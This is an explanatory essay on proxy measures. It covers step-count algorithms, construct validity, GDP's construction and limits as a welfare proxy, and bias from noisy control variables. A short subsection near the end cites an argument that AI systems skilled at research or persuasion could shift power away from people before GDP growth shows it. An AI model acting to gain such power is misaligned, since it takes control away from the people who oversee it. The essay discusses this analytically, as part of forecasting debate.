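# Operationalization and proxy failure: what changes when a measurable stand-in such as GDP replaces the thing it measures

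## How a concept becomes a number

Operationalization means choosing a procedure that turns something people care about but cannot count, such as welfare, learning or health, into something they can count. Economists do this when they judge a country's welfare by its GDP, as do schools that judge learning by test marks and developers who train an AI system to raise a score. The choice limits what a study can conclude from the number, even if nobody has a reason to raise it. A separate danger is that a number that tracked the real thing well can stop tracking it once people or governments try to raise it, or a training algorithm optimizes for it.

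Suppose a doctor wants to know how healthy her patients are. Health is the *construct*, the phenomenon she wants to know about or improve (papers on AI call it the true objective or true utility). She cannot observe it directly, so she gives each patient a wristband and records the average number of steps per day. Choosing the wristband, the software and the averaging rule is the *operationalization*. The resulting number, say 6,200, is a *measure*. When she treats it as information about health, it becomes a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for a construct. If an insurer then pays patients who reach 8,000 steps, that figure is a *target*.

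Even the step count has to be calculated. The wristband records acceleration along three axes, dozens of times a second, and an algorithm decides which stretches of the signal are steps. *Comparing Step Counting Algorithms for High-Resolution Wrist Accelerometry Data in NHANES 2011-2014* (Koffman, Crainiceanu and Muschelli, 2024) compares five such algorithms on the same recordings from a national US health survey. The algorithms' estimates of the average adult's daily steps ranged from 2,453 to 12,169.

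### Bridgman and the set of operations

According to one famous view of measurement, there is no answer to which of the five counts is the real number of steps, because each algorithm defines its own quantity.

The view goes back to the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman, who wrote in *The Logic of Modern Physics* that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations" (Bridgman, 1927). He had reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge failed there, so he had a practical reason to ask what a quantity means where no instrument can measure it. Einstein's work gave him another reason. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not. Einstein showed that the claim that they are simultaneous has no definite meaning until someone specifies how an observer would decide it, and Bridgman extended the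 lesson to all concepts.

Bridgman's main example is length. A person can measure the length of a house by laying a rod against it end to end and counting. A surveyor finds the length of a large piece of land by measuring angles between beams of light and calculating, assuming that light travels straight and that Euclid's geometry holds. These are different operations, so for Bridgman they define different concepts, tactual length and optical length, and strictly each should have its own name. People use one word because the two procedures give the same number, within experimental error, wherever both are possible. He thought this was convenient but risky, because procedures that agree under familiar conditions may give different numbers under unfamiliar ones.

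By that rule, the survey data contain five concepts of a step. These concepts do not qualify for a shared name, because they give different results for the same recordings.

Philosophers have mostly abandoned this doctrine, which came to be called operationalism, as an account of meaning. One objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) credits to Donald Gillies, is that if a procedure defines its concept, the procedure is automatically valid. Nobody could then say that an algorithm undercounts steps. But people do say this, and they can check it by filming someone and counting. According to *Self-Supervised Machine Learning to Characterize Step Counts from Wrist-Worn Accelerometers*, wrist devices routinely miss the camera's count by more than 20%. "Step" must therefore mean something that both the camera and the wristband can count correctly or incorrectly.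 Carl Hempel objected that if every new procedure brings a new concept, there will be endless concepts of length and temperature, and science would lose the simple, unified account of nature it seeks. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his formula was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". His caution still applies, because it takes evidence to show that two procedures measure the same thing, as it did with the step counts.

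Researchers still use operational definitions as a working habit. The psychologist Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, operationalized hunger as the time since the last feeding because he needed something he could control in an experiment. He did not deny that hunger is a feeling. On the philosopher Uljana Feest's reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, an operational definition is a partial and provisional statement of which observations will count as signs of the thing. Researchers should still give their readers the exact procedure, and good ones repeat the analysis with a different procedure to see whether the result holds. For example, Koffman and colleagues cite an earlier survey analysis in which the average step count dropped from 9,676 to 6,540 after a slight change in the algorithm.

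### Cronbach and Meehl's network of predictions

If the procedure does not define the concept, we need separate evidence that it measures the concept well. A step count can be checked against camera footage, but health, anxiety and intelligence have no comparable check, because any standard we might use is open to the same doubts as the measure itself.

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl took up this problem after a professional committee had tried to set standards for psychological tests. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), they proposed that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. These laws connect it to other constructs and, directly or indirectly, to things people can observe. They called this system a nomological network (from the Greek for "law"). *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the construct for a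 stated use, and researchers assess it by checking whether the measure relates to other variables as the laws in the network imply.

Their worked example, with invented figures, starts from a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. This correlation shows only that X predicts sweating. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety goes further, and X might instead measure academic ambition, so the researcher collects more evidence. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and patients with an anxiety diagnosis score higher on it than other groups. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aim, which would be unlikely if it measured ambition. No single result proves that X measures anxiety, but that interpretation predicts the correlations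 that were found and none of those that were absent.

The same reasoning is a reply to Bridgman. Two different procedures measure the same thing if their places in the network tie them to the same construct, even if nobody ever compares them directly. This is why physicists speak of the temperature of both the sun and a room.

The five step algorithms do well by this standard. The median correlation between their counts is 0.91. All of them show people walking less from about the age of 50, and all of them predict death, as one would expect of a measure connected with health. Koffman and colleagues tested this prediction on people aged 50 to 79 using concordance, which is roughly the share of pairs in which the person with the higher predicted risk dies sooner. Guessing would give 0.5, age alone gave 0.67, and the step counts gave 0.70 to 0.73.

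So the algorithms plausibly measure the same thing, contrary to Bridgman's rule. But this type of evidence cannot show whether Americans average 2,500 steps or 12,000, because multiplying every count by five would not change the correlations or the concordance.

Failed predictions are harder to interpret than successful ones. Suppose a group with very low step counts lives unusually long. The step count may be a poor measure of their physical activity, perhaps because they cycle. Or the theory that activity protects people may be wrong, or the study may have been too short to test it. Cronbach and Meehl accepted that the data alone often cannot show which explanation is right, and insisted that anyone who then changes the test or the theory must collect new data.

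They also warned against asking whether a test "is valid" rather than how much of the variation in its scores comes from the construct. Correlations can sometimes put bounds on that share, because the square of a correlation is the share of variance that two variables have in common. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition is no part of creativity. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant, so the construct's share is at most 84%. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity, 0.60², or 36%, is a tentative lower bound on that share.

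### Effects and ingredients

Many measures combine several *indicators*, which are individual observed items such as answers to a questionnaire. A *composite index* is the single number produced by weighting and adding them. Causation can run from the construct to the indicators or from the indicators to the construct, and one has to know which before judging the index.

Franklin, Peasgood and Tennant (2025), in *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs*, use health questionnaires to illustrate two ways indicators can relate to a concept. The PHQ-9 asks nine questions about symptoms such as tiredness and poor concentration, and adds the answers into a depression score from 0 to 27. On the usual view its indicators are *reflective*, meaning that depression causes the symptoms. Without the question about tiredness, the form would still measure depression, but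 less accurately. The EQ-5D asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. Franklin and colleagues think its indicators are better understood as *formative*, meaning that these five things make up quality of life rather than being caused by it. On this view, removing mobility would change which construct the form measures. Other researchers dispute how to classify the EQ-5D, and Franklin and colleagues would rather settle the matter by theory than by how well each model fits a particular dataset.

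The distinction between reflective and formative indicators changes what counts as evidence. Reflective indicators should correlate with one another because they have a common cause. Formative indicators need not, so a low correlation between pain and mobility does not count against the EQ-5D. The distinction also changes what happens when someone acts on an indicator. On the formative reading, relieving a patient's pain improves quality of life because pain is part of it. A reflective score, however, can change when the thing it measures does not. Franklin and colleagues imagine a therapy that curbs overeating but has no effect on depression. The patient's score on the appetite question improves, which lowers the overall depression score.

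Step count is an effect of health, because healthy people can walk more. Walking is also part of physical activity, which may improve health. A doctor who hopes to make patients healthier by getting them to walk is relying on activity to improve health.

### Three kinds of proxy

A proxy can fall short of its construct in different ways. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* sorts proxies by how they relate to the features that matter.

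A *subset proxy* covers only some of those features. Neth's example is step count. Health depends on many factors, most of them hard to measure, and step count is one that is easy to measure.

A proxy can also include every feature that matters but give them the wrong weights. Suppose a patient's health depends on two things, freedom from pain (x) and mobility (y), and the right formula is 3x + y. A clinic that does not know the weights uses x + y instead. A patient with x = 2 and y = 5 then scores 7, and one with x = 3 and y = 3 scores 6. The right formula gives them 11 and 12, so the clinic ranks the two patients in the wrong order even though it has all the relevant data.

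A *correlated proxy* measures none of the features that matter and is useful only because it tends to move with them. Step count becomes a correlated proxy if the doctor defines health as the absence of disease, because walking is then not part of health. So the same number can be a different kind of proxy depending on how one describes the construct.

Millimet and Paloyo (2026), in *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices*, point out that omitting a component of a formative index is equivalent to giving that component a weight of zero, so a subset proxy is formally an extreme case of wrong weights. But correcting the weights requires no new data if the missing features have already been recorded, whereas fixing a subset proxy requires measuring what it leaves out. A correlated proxy requires investigating why the correlation holds and whether it will last.

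### Describing, explaining and steering

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". People draw inferences from a proxy for at least three purposes: to describe current conditions, to explain causes, and to change the construct by acting on the number. Showing that a proxy is valid for one purpose does not show that it is valid for another.

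Any of the five step-counting algorithms can rank people by how much they walk, but the estimate of how much a population walks depends on which one is used. Some earlier studies put the average at around 9,200 steps a day, which Koffman and colleagues convert to 1.2 to 1.5 hours of walking. That would be surprising in a country where, by official estimate, only a fifth of people get the recommended 2.5 to 5 hours of moderate activity a week, unless most of that walking is slow.

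Even a perfectly accurate step count could mislead a study of causes. In *Steps per Day and All-Cause Mortality in Middle-aged Adults*, the people who walked least had the highest rates of cardiovascular disease, hypertension and diabetes. Illness may have kept them from walking, in which case their low counts were partly a result of what later killed them. The researchers adjusted for these conditions but could not rule this out. The size of the estimated effect also depends on the algorithm used to count steps. In the comparison of five algorithms, an extra 500 steps a day was associated with a 12% lower risk of death under one algorithm and a 4% lower risk under another, although all five predicted death about equally well. When an algorithm registers few steps, 500 steps make up a large part of the difference between people, so each step appears to have a larger effect.

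Using a number to steer people further requires that whatever they do to raise it also raises the construct. Often it does. A systematic review cited in *Stepping towards More Intuitive Physical Activity Metrics with Wrist-Worn Accelerometry* found that wearing a consumer activity tracker makes people more active. But a wristband registers wrist movements, so someone who wants the insurer's money can shake it. Cronbach and Meehl discussed a similar case, coaching for tests. The test keeps its validity if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the pupil's marks, but if only the marks rise, the test was a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once it is used for control, is about steering. Even conclusive evidence that walking prolongs life would not apply to people who shook the wristband, because it would come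 from people who walked.

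## What GDP counts and what it is used to stand for

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a quarter or a year. Economists developed it to measure production, but governments, lenders and journalists have since come to read it as a sign of how well people live. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, says it has slowly become "a proxy for overall societal well-being". How good a proxy it is depends on what it includes and on the assumptions needed to infer welfare from it.

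### How statisticians build the number

Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for £1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for £1.80, and the baker sells the bread for £3. Adding the three sales would give £5.80 and count the wheat three times. Statisticians therefore count only *final* output, here the £3 of bread, because its buyer does not use it to make something else for sale. They get the same £3 by adding up what each business contributes: £1 from the farmer, 80p from the miller and £1.20 from the baker. Adding up incomes also gives £3, since whatever a business earns beyond its purchases goes to somebody as wages, rent, interest or profit. Allin, Coyle and Jackson, in *Moving beyond GDP is key to tackling a world in crisis*, trace GDP's authority to the fact that one figure measures output, spending and income.

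On the spending side, the sum is:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Imports are subtracted because some of the spending goes on things made abroad. A firm that buys £1 million of foreign machinery raises both investment and imports by £1 million, so GDP does not change. "Gross" means before deducting wear on machines and buildings.

Bread and haircuts have no common unit, so statisticians multiply each quantity by its price. GDP is in effect a composite index weighted by price, in which a £30 haircut counts as much as ten £3 loaves. The usual justification for using prices is that people keep buying a thing until one more unit is worth about its price to them. But the price does not show how much more they would have paid for the units they already have. Tap water is cheap and makes up little of GDP, although people need water to live. State schools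 and police forces don't sell their services, so statisticians have often valued their output at cost, which is mainly salaries. Under that method, a school that starts teaching better with the same staff adds no more to GDP than it did before.

GDP also depends on a rule for which activities count as production, called the *production boundary*. Restaurant meals fall inside it, but home-cooked meals do not. Simon Kuznets, the economist who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, a forerunner of GDP, left out the rent that homeowners save by living in their own houses. In *National Income, 1929-1932* (1934), he estimated this rent at about $2.7 billion for 1930, but doubted that owning a home was participation in the economy in the way that a job is. Today's accounts include this rent. The Soviet Union drew the boundary differently and, according to the Australian news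 site The Point, counted goods but not services.

The boundary was hardest to draw where people sold little of what they produced. Messac, in *What is an economy?*, describes how Phyllis Deane struggled in the 1940s to estimate the "national" incomes of British colonies in central Africa, where most people lived by subsistence farming. Iyoda (2022) quotes the national accountant Vanoli, who reports general agreement that unpaid housework and care belong in the accounts in principle. Accountants still leave them out "for practical reasons", and Vanoli proposes estimating them separately every five or ten years.

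GDP can rise because a country makes more or because prices go up. To separate the two, statisticians *deflate* the total, dividing it by a price index. This step makes a large difference to Kuznets's figures for the Great Depression. Between 1929 and 1932, the income Americans received fell by 40% in dollars. The cost of living fell by about a fifth, so the purchasing power of that income fell by only about 25% (0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75). Kuznets also calculated a broader total that accounted for business losses. It fell by 53% in dollars, and by 30 to 40% once he allowed for wholesale prices. He did not think he could make the adjustment satisfactorily. The best cost-of-living index covered only urban wage earners, and its weights came from a survey fifteen years old.

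Like the five step-counting algorithms, these calculations give the same direction but different sizes. Modern price indices are much better, but they still work best when the same goods are on sale in both years. When a phone replaces a camera, a map and a music player, someone has to judge how much of its price pays for better quality.

### From output to welfare

Nobody can observe the welfare of a nation directly, so people infer it from output by way of income and living standards.

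GDP can overstate residents' income, because some output has to replace worn-out equipment and some goes to foreign owners. Ireland's statistics office reported real GDP growth of 26% for 2015, mainly because multinational companies had moved assets such as patents there, but Irish households did not become a quarter richer. Income can also exceed output. In 1932, by Kuznets's estimate, American businesses paid individuals $48.9 billion but produced only $39.4 billion, and took the difference as losses.

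Using average income to measure living standards assumes that the average describes the typical household. If ten people have the same income and one doubles hers while the others gain nothing, the average rises by 10%. Losses during the Depression were also uneven, which average income doesn't show. In the basic industries where Kuznets could separate salaries from wages, total salaries fell by 41% and total wages by 60%, while property income across the whole economy fell by only 30%.

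The last step, from living standards to welfare, relies most on untested assumptions. It assumes that the things people cannot buy, such as health, free time and companionship, either matter little or improve along with the things they can. It also assumes that an extra pound does as much good for a rich person as for a poor one. Kuznets knew that this step was a substitution. His encyclopaedia article on national income, discussed in an extract from Columbia University Press' *"National Income" in the Encyclopaedia Of the Social Sciences*, included the satisfaction people get from economic activity in the concept. Since nobody could measure satisfaction, he used the income people received and consumed instead.

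The expert group's report describes a case where this last assumption failed. In North America, GDP grew strongly between 2000 and 2020, but healthy life expectancy stalled in the early 2010s and began to fall even before the COVID-19 pandemic. GDP also doesn't account for what current production leaves for later years. A country that fells its forests and sells the timber adds the sales to this year's GDP but subtracts nothing for the lost forest.

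In Neth's terms, GDP is a subset proxy for welfare because it covers only some of what matters. It also gives the wrong weights to the parts it covers, unless market prices match each part's contribution to welfare.

### Kuznets's warning to Congress

The warning against reading GDP as a measure of welfare dates back to the first official figures. In 1932 the US Senate passed a resolution by Senator Robert La Follette asking for estimates of national income. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), La Follette thought that federal spending could help end the Depression and wanted better data to decide where the money should go. The government borrowed Kuznets from a private research institute to run the study. The US Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934), the resulting report, went to the Senate in January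 1934 and acknowledges that Kuznets was responsible for the text.

In the opening pages, he warned senators against misusing his numbers. Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* reprints the main passages. He wrote that a definite figure often misleadingly suggests "a precision and simplicity in the outlines of the object measured". He thought national income was especially open to abuse because social groups fight over it and simplified arguments are often more effective. People "all too commonly" inferred, he wrote, that a 30% fall in national income means a 30% fall in welfare, or that a nation with twice its neighbour's income is twice as well off or can carry twice the debt. He said such statements could be true only with "a host of 'ifs'".

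*Beyond GDP* (Center for Global Development, 2026) quotes Simon Kuznets's best-known sentence in full: a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income as defined above". People who quote it, including the UN expert group, often drop "as defined above". With those words, Kuznets was objecting to inferences from one particular definition, and he had a better one in mind. In 1937 he called for estimates that would subtract whatever did people "dis-service", starting with all spending on armaments. According to the economist Diane Coyle, quoted in *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets*, he lost the argument because the president would soon want to know how much the economy could produce in total, and did not want a measure that fell when the country spent more on arms.

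So the people who settled the definition were choosing a measure of productive capacity, and for that purpose tanks belong in it.

### Paid care and free maps

Two neighbours, Anna and Beth, each look after an elderly father at home without pay. If they swap, and each pays the other £25,000 a year to look after her father, GDP rises by £50,000. The payments cancel out, so neither woman can buy anything more than before, and both may now owe income tax. The fathers get the same hours of care from somebody they know less well, so welfare has stayed the same or fallen.

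Real cases usually combine this effect with a gain in output. Suppose Anna takes an office job in which she produces £32,000 worth of work a year, and pays a previously unemployed carer £25,000 a year to look after her father. GDP rises by £57,000, of which £32,000 is new output and £25,000 is care that her father was already getting.

*GDP has lost its usefulness as a measure of real growth*, published in November 2024 by Charles Goodhart, the economist who formulated Goodhart's law, and the journalist David Goodhart, begins with the old textbook example that GDP falls if a man marries his maid. In their modern version, a middle-aged person gives up a job to care for a relative. GDP loses that person's output and the care home fees, but the relative is usually happier at home, and the state may save around £50,000 a year.

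Goodhart and Goodhart argue that the same omission distorts the record of growth. The share of British women in full-time paid work rose from about 25% in the late 1950s to over 70% by the late 1990s. The accounts included what these women produced at work but not the work they no longer did at home. When a homemaker with an employed partner took a job and the couple hired a childminder, one paid job became three. Now that the population is ageing and more people need care from their families, the omission has the opposite effect and makes growth look worse than it is. They cite an estimate by the British statistics office that counting unpaid household work would have raised GDP in 2016 by £1.24 trillion, or 63%.

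That estimate depends on the price assigned to an hour of unpaid work. A surgeon who looks after her mother produces, say, £13 an hour at a carer's wage, but £60 an hour at the wage she gives up. Goodhart and Goodhart also say that including family care would raise GDP's growth rate as well as its level, which is true only if family care is growing faster than the rest of the economy. Neither objection undermines their main point that GDP changes by more than output does when work moves between home and market.

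From this they argue for turning Britain's childcare subsidy into an allowance that parents could also use to stay at home. We could not tell from a better GDP figure whether this would make families better off, because that depends on what parents want, how children fare, and what having her own income is worth to a mother.

GDP counts services at their price, so it can miss the benefit of free digital ones. Suppose 1,000 households in a town each pay £50 a year for a navigation service that a local firm produces. A free app then appears that works equally well and costs almost nothing to run. Everyone switches, the firm closes, and GDP falls by £50,000, although the town has the same navigation as before. The firm's former staff then find other jobs and produce £50,000 worth of other things, which the households buy with the money they have saved. GDP returns to its original level, even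 though the town now has £50,000 worth of other things in addition to the same navigation.

If statisticians treated the app as the old service with its price cut to zero, adjusting GDP for prices would show the gain. Instead, they tend to treat it as a different product, and the old one drops out of the price index. The advertising that pays for the app does not count as final output either, because it is a cost of selling other goods. Goodhart and Goodhart give the example of video calls, which are perhaps the most important change of recent years for many people but are hardly visible in GDP. Countries are due to adopt the latest revision of the international accounting rules by 2030. The expert group expects it to help somewhat but to leave much of this value outside headline GDP.

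### In defence of GDP

GDP could still be a good proxy in practice if the things it omits are small or rise and fall with it. Charles Jones and Peter Klenow tested this in *Beyond GDP? Welfare across Countries and Time* (2016). They imagined a person who will live in a country but doesn't know whether she will be rich or poor there, or how long she will live. They then asked what factor λ everyone's consumption in the United States would have to be multiplied by to make her indifferent between living there and in the other country. If λ is 0.5, the other country's welfare is half the American level, measured in consumption.

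In the simplest version of their model, this factor is the sum of four comparisons with the United States:

log λ = value of extra years of life + log(c / c_US) + value of extra leisure − ½(σ² − σ²_US)

Here c is average consumption and σ² is the variance of log consumption, a measure of inequality. The last term is negative for a country more unequal than the United States, because the imagined person might be one of its poor.

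GDP per head had a correlation of 0.98 with Jones and Klenow's welfare measure overall, but it was a much less reliable guide to welfare in individual countries. The median gap between the two measures was about 35% in the 13 countries for which they had detailed household surveys. GDP per head in France was 67% of the American figure, but welfare was 92%, because the French lived longer, worked less and shared consumption more equally. In South Africa, GDP per head was 16% of the American figure and welfare was 7%, largely because of early deaths and inequality.

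A correlation of 0.98 and a typical error of 35% are compatible because GDP per head differs so widely between countries. In the poorest country Jones and Klenow studied, it was little more than 1% of the American level, and across so wide a range a 35% error barely lowers the correlation. GDP per head is therefore good evidence that Americans are better off than Malawians, but not that they are better off than the French. GDP growth tracks improvements in welfare as long as the gap between a country's GDP per head and its welfare stays the same, but that gap changes when life expectancy, working hours or inequality do. The welfare measure also has weaknesses, since it leaves out pollution and crime, and its results depend on how much Jones and Klenow assume a year of life is worth.

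Another defence is that for some purposes GDP is not a proxy. A government fighting a recession wants to know how far production has dropped. Policy Research in Macroeconomics calculates that if GDP has fallen by £100 billion, and each pound of public spending raises it by £2.50, the government needs to spend £40 billion to reverse the fall. Family care is rightly left out of this calculation because it does not collapse when businesses stop investing.

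Statisticians publish GDP every quarter under rules that most countries share, and outsiders can check it, for instance against satellite images of lights at night. The expert group, whose task was to look beyond GDP, concedes that the measure's narrowness is also a strength, because a single figure is easy to communicate and to compare across countries and years. The group also credits output growth with paying for health systems and schools, and so with longer lives and fewer infant deaths.

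### The alternatives and their costs

The most conservative repair keeps GDP and adds the value of free goods. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and colleagues proposed this in *GDP-B* (2019); the B stands for benefits. To find out what a free service is worth, they offered people money to give it up for a while, and made some of them go through with it so that the answers had consequences. Counting Facebook this way would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth. In the town with the free app, GDP-B would rise by the £50,000 that GDP leaves out.

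GDP-B requires a new experiment for every important free product, repeated as tastes change. The answers also may not measure how much a product benefits people as a group. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students about TikTok and Instagram. Students wanted money to leave while everyone else stayed, but many would have preferred that nobody used the platforms. Adding up the payments each person would accept to leave while others stay then shows a large benefit from something that makes the group worse off. GDP-B also omits unpaid care and the depletion of forests.

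A composite index can cover far more, but someone has to choose the weights. Different weights can reverse the order of two countries, as they did with the clinic's two patients, and there is no agreed formula for welfare to check the ranking against.

The expert group finds a fault in each possible source of weights. Deriving them statistically from patterns in the data only hides the value judgement. Equal weights, which the UN's Human Development Index uses for health, education and income, are easy to explain but "essentially arbitrary". Panels of experts or citizens make the judgement openly, but the outcome depends on who sits on the panel and how the organisers put the questions. For its own broad index, the group would prefer weights based on what people themselves care about, which economists can estimate from people's choices or from surveys of life satisfaction. Economists have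 usable estimates for health, but none yet for several other dimensions.

GDP has this problem too. It takes its weights from market prices and, by Millimet and Paloyo's reasoning, gives unpaid care a weight of zero. Its advantage is that buyers and sellers set the prices, so no committee has to defend them.

The group considered two headline figures. One would start from household income per head and lower it for countries more unequal than a fixed reference level, or raise it for more equal ones. The other would make the same adjustment, then reduce the result for poor outcomes in health, the environment and perhaps other areas. The group's members could not agree on either. The United Nations (2026) reported in September that member states also disagree, with some wanting no headline number, some a few and others a single index. Negotiations on a General Assembly resolution are to follow.

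The group did agree on a dashboard, a set of indicators that are not combined into a single number. Its 31 indicators include conflict deaths, life satisfaction and the wealth share of the richest 1%, and close to half come from the UN's existing development goals. A dashboard shows which things are getting worse, whereas an index could hide a decline in health behind a rise in income. But the group acknowledges that when one indicator improves and another deteriorates, a dashboard doesn't show whether the country is better off overall.

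The Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) draws on 59 measures published annually and seven updated quarterly. In the September bulletin, real GDP per head and the share of energy from low-carbon sources were up. Fewer people reported low life satisfaction than five years earlier, during the pandemic. But people's ratings of their own health had worsened, and the share of young people not in education, work or training had risen. About one person in four trusted the government, as before. The statisticians conclude that progress "has not been consistent". To judge whether life in Britain has improved overall, a reader has to decide how much a healthy year is worth against a higher income. When the measures are combined into a single index, its makers make that decision for the reader.

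A long list of indicators may also fail to replace GDP. The Bennett School's *Beyond GDP* (2026) quotes a letter to the UN Secretary-General in which a group of economists objected that if every indicator counts as a core measure of progress, "then none truly is". Participants in the expert group's consultations feared that too much complexity would leave GDP as the default. Slow publication is another obstacle, since several of the dashboard's indicators come out two to four years late.

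Most of the 31 indicators are proxies themselves. For social capital, the group uses the share of people who say that most people can be trusted, and for regional inequality, the share of the rural population living within two kilometres of an all-season road. Each of these raises the same questions about validity as GDP does, and statisticians have had far less time to answer them. On human rights, the group says that torture and forced disappearances "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics" and wants governments to monitor them in other ways.

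### GDP as a yardstick for AI

Some forecasters use GDP as a stand-in for the effect of AI, and date the arrival of transformative AI by when economic growth accelerates. Daniel Kokotajlo argued against this in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He thinks the date that matters for planning is when people can no longer prevent a bad outcome. That may come before growth picks up, because AI systems that are very good at research or persuasion could shift power before most businesses have adopted them. GDP can also rise for reasons largely unrelated to what AI does. Building a data centre adds to GDP, except for the value of anything imported, even if the finished centre stands idle. A rise in GDP also wouldn't show whether AI was doing people good. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP thinks that AI may bring much faster productivity growth, mass unemployment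 or both, and calls it "myopic" to judge AI's merit to society by its contribution to GDP alone.

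## When the proxy is the cause or the control variable

Researchers who study life expectancy, democracy or war often include GDP per head in their calculations. Sometimes it is the suspected cause. More often it is a *control variable*, which they hold constant to compare countries with similar GDP per head. In both roles it usually stands in for something broader, such as living standards. This substitution changes the study's *estimand*, the quantity it estimates, even if nobody has any reason to manipulate GDP.

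### Random error in the proxy

Suppose that living standards, x*, affect life expectancy, y:

y = βx* + ε

Here β is the effect of one unit of living standards, and ε is everything else that affects life expectancy, which we take to be unrelated to x*. Researchers cannot observe x*, so they use a proxy x = x* + u, where u is random error unrelated to x* and ε. They then run a regression, which finds the straight line that best predicts y from x. The slope of that line is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Because u is unrelated to everything else,

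cov(x, y) = cov(x* + u, βx* + ε) = β var(x*)

var(x) = var(x*) + var(u)

and therefore

slope = β × var(x*) / (var(x*) + var(u))

The fraction that multiplies β is the shrinkage factor, which statisticians call the proxy's *reliability*. It is below 1 whenever the proxy has any error, so the estimated slope is closer to zero than the true effect. If the error varies as much as living standards do, the study finds half the effect. Collecting more data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this bias.

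This shrinkage is called *attenuation*. Bellemare (2015), in *'Metrics Monday*, recalls a colleague calling it "the good kind of bias", because a researcher who finds an effect despite it can say that the true effect is at least that large. But the error in the proxy also distorts the results for other variables, and can make them appear to have effects that they don't have.

Let w be a score for how democratic a country is. Suppose x* and w both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and that only living standards affect life expectancy, with β = 1. The proxy is again x* plus random error, this time with variance 1. A regression of y on both x and w gives them coefficients b and c, which have to satisfy two equations:

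cov(x, y) = b var(x) + c cov(x, w), or 1 = 2b + 0.5c

cov(w, y) = b cov(x, w) + c var(w), or 0.5 = 0.5b + c

The solution is b = 3/7, about 0.43, and c = 2/7, about 0.29. Democracy has no effect in this example, yet its estimated effect is two-thirds as large as the proxy's. This happens because democratic countries tend to have higher living standards, so the democracy score helps predict the part of living standards that the noisy proxy misses. This is called *residual confounding*. Without the control, the democracy score would have had a coefficient of 0.5, so controlling for the proxy removed less than half of the distortion.

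According to *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026), the leftover bias depends on three things: how strongly the true confounder affects the outcome, how much error the proxy contains, and how closely the proxy is related to the suspected cause. In the example, the first two are both 1. For the third, regressing w on x gives a slope of 0.25 and leaves 0.875 of the variance of w unexplained. Dividing the slope by that remainder gives 0.29, which is the entire false effect. A researcher can calculate the third from the data but has to make assumptions about the other two.

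More elaborate statistical methods have the same problem. Double machine learning uses algorithms to predict both the outcome and the suspected cause from a large number of controls, and then compares the parts of each that the controls don't predict. *Double Machine Learning with Mismeasured High-Dimensional Controls* (2024) proves that errors in the controls bias the results, and that with a single control this is the familiar bias from measurement error.

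### Why large studies are not safer

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather raised both ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, as it should, because ice cream does not cause drowning. But when they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, the correlation was still 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 runs of the simulation, ice-cream sales still appeared to predict deaths after they had controlled for the ratings.

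A bigger sample makes this mistake more likely, because it makes even a small leftover correlation statistically significant. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time would give one. With 300 observations, measures with a reliability of 0.8, and a confounder that correlates 0.4 with both the cause and the outcome, the rate is 9%. With 30,000 observations it is 25%, even though the correlations are only 0.2. If the reliability is 0.4 instead, the rates are 19% and 76%.

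They also found that false positives were most common at moderate reliability. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced this to an assumption that the cause and the control are equally unreliable. When both are nearly pure noise, a test detects neither true effects nor false ones. But if researchers measure the cause well, a less reliable control always leaves more of the false association. Zoh and colleagues write about nutrition research, where some controls are very poor. In one pooled analysis they cite, people's reports of what they ate explained less than 10% of the variance in their actual energy intake. In the democracy example, a control with a reliability of 10% would leave a false effect of 0.46, compared with 0.5 for no control.

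A noisy control is still usually better than none. Zhang and Lee (2024), in *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder*, show that it is guaranteed to be better if certain relations between the variables always run in the same direction and the error does not depend on the cause or the outcome.

### Controlling for GDP per head

The harm from using GDP per head as a control depends on which countries a study covers. Jones and Klenow found a correlation of 0.98 between GDP per head and their welfare measure. If the differences between the two were random, GDP per head would have a reliability of 0.98², or 0.96, and the false effect of democracy in a worldwide study like the one above would be only about 0.03. But if a study covered only rich countries, and the standard deviation of living standards among them were a fifth of the worldwide figure,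 the same error would be as large as the differences in living standards, and the false effect would return to 0.29.

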